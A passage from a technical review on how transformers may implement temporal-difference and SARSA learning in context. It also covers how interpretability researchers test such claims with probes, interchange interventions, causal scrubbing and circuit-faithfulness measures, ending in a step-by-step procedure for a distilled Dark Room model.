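The head multiplies each score by αφᵢ, averages the results and adds the average to w, which is exactly one batch SARSA update. The model then outputs the new w. A separate program uses this w to choose actions, collects 20 more steps of experience, and puts w and the new steps into the next prompt. The results of earlier learning therefore pass between prompts through w, whereas a distilled model has to recover them from the episode history.

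Actor-critic methods learn two sets of parameters, one for the policy (the actor) and one for the values (the critic). Liang and Lai showed that a single layer can update both with the same attention scores. For the critic, the head copies state features, and for the actor, it copies precomputed vectors from the prompt that indicate how to make each recorded action more likely. When the prompt contained raw policy features instead, the model no longer learned the exact update for the actor, so part of the computation that improves the policy happens outside the transformer.

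Liang and Lai trained their model to copy the correct update, so its learning SARSA is less surprising than Wang and colleagues' model learning TD. For SARSA, the loss was half the squared distance between the model's new w and the one SARSA would produce. After training on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, the learned blocks had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the construction. On 100 new tasks, the model's returns closely followed those of the real algorithms. The model and the algorithms fell short of the best possible policy by a similar amount, which Liang and Lai attribute to the limits of a linear value estimate.

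They also proved that training converges to the correct weights if it starts close enough to them. The proof assumes linear attention, sufficiently varied tasks, infinitely small training steps, and initial values of zero for certain blocks. In the experiments, training succeeded even though the important blocks started from small random values, so the method may work more widely than the theorem guarantees. Zhao and colleagues proved convergence from any starting point, but for an auxiliary objective defined over only the attention parameters that affect the TD computation.

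Liang and Lai's construction does not carry over directly to ordinary attention, because a TD error can be negative and softmax or ReLU weights cannot. In their experiments, softmax attention and a single ReLU head both did worse than the algorithm they were copying, while two ReLU heads matched it. Two heads are enough in principle because one can handle positive errors and the other negative ones.

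### TD learning with softmax attention

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, found a version of TD learning that suits the softmax. Each layer updates the value of a state s by

v(s) ← v(s) + Σₖ δₖ K(sₖ, s)

where sₖ is the state at the start of transition k, and K is a softmax weight that is larger when sₖ and s have similar features. The weights for each s sum to 1. Each token holds a state and a reward, along with two memory entries for the state's current value and the discounted value of the next state. The head computes the TD error from these entries when it forms its value vectors, so the error can be negative although the attention weights cannot. A second head, or a fixed operation that does the same job, copies each state's discounted value to the token before it. This is another step that a causal transformer could not perform.

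In the two-state example, suppose A and B each give 95% of their attention to their own transition and 5% to the other. After one layer, V(A) is 0.05 instead of 0, because A gives some attention to B's rewarded transition. After two layers, it is 0.82. Value spreads less sharply than with linear attention, but most of it still moves one transition per layer.

Xie and colleagues proved that the error shrinks with depth, down to a level that depends on the length of the context. The proof requires that more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention go to its own visits, which is 95% when γ = 0.9. At that γ, the guaranteed reduction is less than 5% per layer, so at least 14 layers are needed to guarantee that the initial error halves. Actual models can improve much faster, as the example does.

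They also proved that, if all layers share weights of a restricted form, these weights minimise a pretraining loss as the context and then the depth grow without limit. In experiments with three shared layers, the trained weights added the reward and the next state's value and subtracted the current value, as TD learning requires. This evidence is somewhat weaker than for linear attention because the researchers fixed some weights so that the model could not overwrite its input, built in the operation that moves values between tokens, and displayed the weights from the training checkpoint that best matched the theory.

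### Where to look for a TD error

The three constructions compute TD errors in different parts of the model:

| Construction | What the model outputs | Where the TD error appears |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Value of the query state | Residual stream of each context token |
| Liang and Lai | Updated parameters | Attention scores, before any softmax |
| Xie and colleagues | Value of the query state | Value vectors inside the attention head |

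A linear probe on the context tokens would find the TD error in the first model, and also in the third, because the error there is a simple sum of stored entries. It would generally fail in the second, where the error depends on both a context token and the separate token that holds w. The search for TD-like features in Llama covered only the residual stream, so researchers who find nothing there should also check attention scores.

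### Tests for an ordinary transformer

**Layer-by-layer estimates.** A researcher can run batch TD on an episode history, save the estimates after each update, and fit a linear probe from each layer to each saved set of estimates. If the model performs one update per layer, the first layer should best match the first update, and so on for later layers. Fitting every probe to the final values would hide this pattern. The histories should include rewards several transitions away, since the estimates otherwise settle after one or two updates, making later updates hard to tell apart.

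The step size is unknown, so the researcher should choose it on separate histories. Wang and colleagues did something similar by training their construction with the step size as its only free parameter. They then compared the trained model with TD in three ways:

- They measured the squared difference between the two sets of values, giving more weight to states that occur more often.
- They fitted a linear function to the model's values and compared its weights with those of TD.
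- They compared how the two estimates respond to small changes in the query state's features.

For a softmax model, the first two measures showed close agreement with TD, but the third got worse during training. The third measure improved on tasks where a linear function could represent the true values exactly. A model can therefore produce values similar to TD's while using the query differently.

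Even a perfect match at every layer would not show how the transformer implements the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues designed a transformer that first condenses the transitions into a few summary tokens and then runs TD on those. In one setting with 2,000 transitions among 24 states, 12 tokens were enough to reproduce 30 TD updates exactly. The estimates are the same as those of a model that rereads the whole history for each update, but changing an original transition after the condensing stage would not affect them.

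In the linear models, each row of the input has a known meaning, so researchers can read the weights directly. An ordinary transformer mixes states, actions and rewards in the same dimensions. For its first layer, researchers can instead calculate the attention score for every pairing of a current state in one token with a current or next state in another. If the model implements Wang and colleagues' construction, the scores should be negative when the two current states match and positive when one token's current state matches the other's next state. Their experiments already included the discount factor, γ, in the input. If the input doesn't include γ, the positive scores should be γ times as large as the negative ones, so researchers could calculate the model's discount factor from the ratio. The method is less reliable in later layers because earlier layers have changed what each token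 contains.

A failed match is weak evidence against TD learning, because the SARSA and softmax constructions use quite different weights. The comparison should allow for differences in scale and sign, and include untrained models as a control.

**Depth and path length.** The number of layers a model needs can help identify its algorithm. The table shows how many layers it takes for a distant reward to affect the estimate at the query token, assuming each state has its own feature and the tokens can share the necessary information.

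| Transitions to the reward | Batch TD | Joining stored paths in pairs | Adding up later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The third column describes a faster form of the backward joining found in maze models. The last column describes a model that sums the discounted rewards after each past visit in one layer and looks up the result in the next layer. A test cannot distinguish these algorithms if the rewards are only one or two transitions away, so it needs longer paths.

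A researcher could train models with one to eight layers and measure how far away a reward can be before the value estimate fails. The states should have unrelated features, and the agent should repeat its route so that a causal model can pass value backwards. Shallow models may learn a different algorithm from deep ones, so it also helps to vary the reward's distance within a single model. If all layers share weights, the researcher could also run a few extra layers at test time. A model that performs TD updates should then account for rewards one transition farther away with each extra layer.

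In Dark Room, 40 of the 81 squares are more than four moves from the centre. If Laskin and colleagues' four-layer model treated the squares as unrelated to each other and performed one TD update per layer, it could not choose a good first move towards a goal on any of those 40 squares. Its nearly optimal scores are therefore evidence against that version of TD learning, but the model could still use TD learning with values that generalise across the grid.

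## Testing whether the proposed algorithm is the right one

Attention scores, probes and patches might all suggest that a distilled model in Dark Room stores the location where it received a reward and returns there. Each result would support one part of this account, but the parts may not combine as the researcher thinks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists testable predictions among its conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. Researchers usually get and test such predictions by writing the algorithm as a graph of variables, changing a variable in both the algorithm and the network, and comparing the results.

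### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The network has a variable for every activation, and the algorithm has only a few variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to a set of activations, and intervening on the variable and on those activations has matching effects.

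The algorithm for Dark Room has two internal variables and one output:

- remembered goal: the square where the last reward in the history came
- current position: the agent's square now
- action: a move that shortens the distance from the current position to the remembered goal

An interchange intervention uses two histories, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base, but with the remembered goal computed from the source. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replacing the activations matched to the remembered goal with those from the source run, and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same action. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these swaps in which the two outputs agree. When two moves start equally short paths to the goal, either can count as agreement.

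This test is a stricter form of activation patching, because the algorithm has to predict the result of every swap, including actions that neither run produced. Suppose that in the base run the agent is in the centre and the goal is above it, so the agent goes up. In the source run, the goal is at A, immediately right of the centre, and the agent is on the far side of A, so it goes left. Patching only the remembered goal from the source run into the base run should make the agent go right, which it did in neither run.

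Both variables are likely to sit at the query token, so the researcher has to replace only part of the residual stream:

h′ = h(base) + UUᵀ ( h(source) − h(base) )

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part to be replaced. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust U until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

The next table compares the goal-return heuristic with value updating. In the base run, the agent found a reward immediately left of the centre by walking straight there, and it is now back in the centre.

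| Variable swapped | Route in the source history | Goal return | Value updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Left | Left |
| Remembered goal | Right, into A | Right | Right |
| Remembered goal | Up, right, down, into A | Right | Up |

The swap from the direct route can support goal return but cannot rule out value updating, because both predict that the agent will go right. The two algorithms predict different moves after the swap from the detour. Under value updating, the copied activations would hold value estimates for the agent's moves rather than a location, and on the earlier assumptions (three passes, no spread between neighbouring squares) these estimates favour "up". If the agent still goes left, the copied activations contain neither the location nor the estimates.

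The choice of swaps affects the score. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. If half of the swaps should leave the action unchanged, copying an irrelevant activation scores 50%. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for swaps that should change the action.

### Causal scrubbing

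Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a complementary test. The researcher replaces everything that the hypothesis treats as replaceable and checks whether the behaviour stays the same, instead of changing a variable to see whether the behaviour changes too. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network, a smaller graph of the algorithm, and a correspondence between them.

Take a run with the goal at A and the agent in the centre. The two-variable algorithm permits three replacements:

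- The activations matched to the remembered goal can come from any other history with its goal at A.
- The activations matched to the current position can come from any history that ends with the agent in the centre.
- All other activations can come from any history at all.

The researcher makes all these replacements at once, working backwards from the output to the input, and repeats this with many random histories. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should go right roughly as often as before. Resampling keeps each activation typical of the model while breaking its connection to this history.

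Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot eliminate every wrong hypothesis. It checks whether histories with the same goal are interchangeable, but not how the model uses the goal. A vague hypothesis also passes too easily. For example, the hypothesis that the action depends on the entire history allows no replacements, so the test cannot reject it. Interchange interventions address this weakness because the hypothesis must predict a specific action after each swap.

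### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, with everything outside it resampled. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for that behaviour, including backups, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. A useful score for faithfulness over whole episodes is

F = (R circuit − R random) / (R model − R random)

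where R is the average return and "random" means an agent that moves at random.

| Criterion | Measure for single actions | Measure for whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Total variation distance between the circuit's and the model's action probabilities | F for each episode, from the first to the last |
| Completeness | Difference between circuit and model in an action's logit after removing the same components from both | Largest gap in return after the same removals |
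| Minimality | Change in action probabilities after removing one component from the circuit | Fall in return after the same removal |

For example, suppose the goal is four moves away, the model earns 17 per episode and a random agent earns 1. Two heads can each retrieve the goal on their own, but the researcher has found only one. The circuit with that head earns 17, so F = 1. When the researcher removes the head from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit earns 1 while the model still earns 17. The gap of 16 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

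If two heads in a circuit do the same job, each looks unnecessary when it is removed alone, so the minimality test should also remove heads in combination. A circuit of five heads has only 32 subsets, so a researcher can test them all. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) check whether two heads do the same job by swapping their query-key weights and, separately, their output-value weights, then measuring how much each swap changes the model's output.

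Published circuits do not always meet these standards. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six circuits from the literature. For two of the six, removing 20% of the circuit's connections had little effect on how well it approximated the model.

A high return doesn't always mean that a circuit is faithful to the model. A distilled model imitates an agent that makes mistakes, so a circuit that omits the components responsible for those mistakes could get a higher return than the model. An F of 1.2 should therefore be treated as just as much a failure of faithfulness as an F of 0.8.

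Testing the algorithm on whole episodes also exposes omissions that tests of single actions miss. Before the first reward, the remembered goal is unset, so the two-variable algorithm doesn't determine where to move. It could pass every swap on rewarded histories and still leave out how the model searches. Running it from an empty context would reveal this omission in the first episode, and the researcher would have to add a search rule, perhaps with a variable for the squares already visited.

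### Directions that matter only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a subspace swap can succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output ignores the first hidden unit. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had changed to 5. The swap activates the dormant second unit because the ignored first unit differs between the two inputs.

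Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary sentences that Zhang and Nanda also used. Swapping along a learned direction in one feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. For a learned direction in the residual stream, the same removal only changed the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%. They consider the residual-stream direction a genuine representation.

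Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the ignored part can also reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the removal leaves the third unit with only 20% of its effect, although that unit carries the signal. It leaves the misleading direction with 40%, so the test wrongly ranks that direction higher. If the researcher rescales what remains to length 1, both directions recover their full effect and the test cannot distinguish them. This is peculiar to a network with a single output, but it shows that the test is unreliable by itself.

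Patching the whole component works better here. Patching the first two units together gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, while patching the third changes the output to 5. In a real network, the components to compare are parts of the architecture, such as a feed-forward layer or the residual stream at one token.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make this comparison the standard for every learned direction. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by +4 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −4, so the first two units together have no effect.

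Training can favour such directions. Distributed alignment search often uses a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows. On a movie-review task in a small Qwen model, it found a direction with three times the effect of changing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. By their standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 was somewhat inflated, because swapping the whole residual stream there reduced the preference by only 123.6%.

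Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that the feed-forward result was never a success, since the swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components may each contribute part of a signal. A study can easily report both measures. The reply's advice to learn the direction from many examples and test it on others is less controversial. In Dark Room, that means testing on goals not used to fit U.

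### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Several different explanations of the same network can all get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained tiny networks on logic gates so that they could check every possibility. (An earlier study of language models doing several tasks has the same title.) One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect mappings to the network's activations, including some for each algorithm.

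The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on more logic gates reduced the number, up to about four gates. These networks have only two binary inputs, so few inputs could rule out an explanation, and the counts probably exaggerate the problem for a model that reads long histories. But a network trained on images of handwritten digits still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

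*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using richer interventions to separate such explanations, and reporting all those that still fit the results. In Dark Room, for example, a model could store the goal and the position separately or store only the displacement between them, and its actions would be the same either way in every episode. The earlier swap between a goal above the centre and a goal at A can separate these two explanations. The agent goes right if the copied activations hold the goal's location, and left, as in the source run, if they hold the displacement. Both explanations could also be correct at different depths, because a model might store the goal in layer 2 and compute the displacement in layer 3.

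### Training seeds and random networks

An explanation that fits one training run, such as the best one in Fang and Rajan, may not fit another. Averaging results over seeds can hide this, since half of the models might track a goal while the other half track values. A fair check is to decide every detail of the analysis using one model, then run it unchanged on the others. The researcher should identify heads by what they do, because head 3 in one model may do something different from head 3 in another. Even if the explanation holds in all ten models tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 26%.

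The method may also find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper cites work in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction all produced plausible explanations of random networks. To check for this, a researcher can run the full analysis on 20 networks with random weights. If the trained model scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

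Labels that describe what an attention head does also need to be tested on new inputs. Haklay and colleagues re-examined a published "previous-token head" on 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

### A procedure for a small distilled model

In this procedure, "stop" means going back to fix the problem before making any claim that depends on that step.

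1. Record learning histories from an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm in many Dark Room tasks, and set some goals aside for testing. Output: histories that run from random movement to competent play. Stop if returns do not rise within them.
2. Train at least ten four-layer models from different seeds, and save checkpoints. Output: returns by episode on the held-out goals, with the weights frozen. Stop if the returns stay flat.
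3. Write each rival explanation as a graph of variables, and choose matched histories on which the rivals imply different actions. Output: a table of predictions, fixed before anyone looks inside the model. Stop if two rivals agree on every history, and change the environment.
4. Compare the model's actions with the table. Output: the average total variation distance from the model to each rival. Stop if the nearest rival is at least half as far from the model as the two closest rivals are from each other, because the match is then too loose to trust.
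5. Look for the variables with retrieval scores, probes and patches in both directions. Output: a layer, token and set of directions for each variable. Stop if the probes work equally well on untrained networks, or if patching the whole residual stream at that place does not change the action.
6. Run interchange interventions on the held-out goals. Output: each rival's accuracy on swaps that should change the action. Stop if two rivals score equally well, or if a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole-state patch.
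7. Apply causal scrubbing, then run the circuit for whole episodes from an empty context. Output: scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Stop if the model still finds its way back to the goal without the circuit, or if the circuit fails at one stage of learning, such as the initial search.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 unchanged on the other seeds and on 20 random networks. Output: the number of models that pass. Stop if the random networks score about as well as the trained ones. If the trained models fall into groups, each group needs its own explanation.
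9. Predict the model's behaviour on a kind of task that it has never seen, and write the prediction down first. For example, put a wall between the centre and a goal two squares to the right, and supply a history in which the agent reached the goal by going up and around. Goal return implies that the agent will keep pushing right against the wall, while value updating and planning both imply "up". Output: predicted and actual routes and returns. Stop if they disagree, and limit the claim to rooms without walls.
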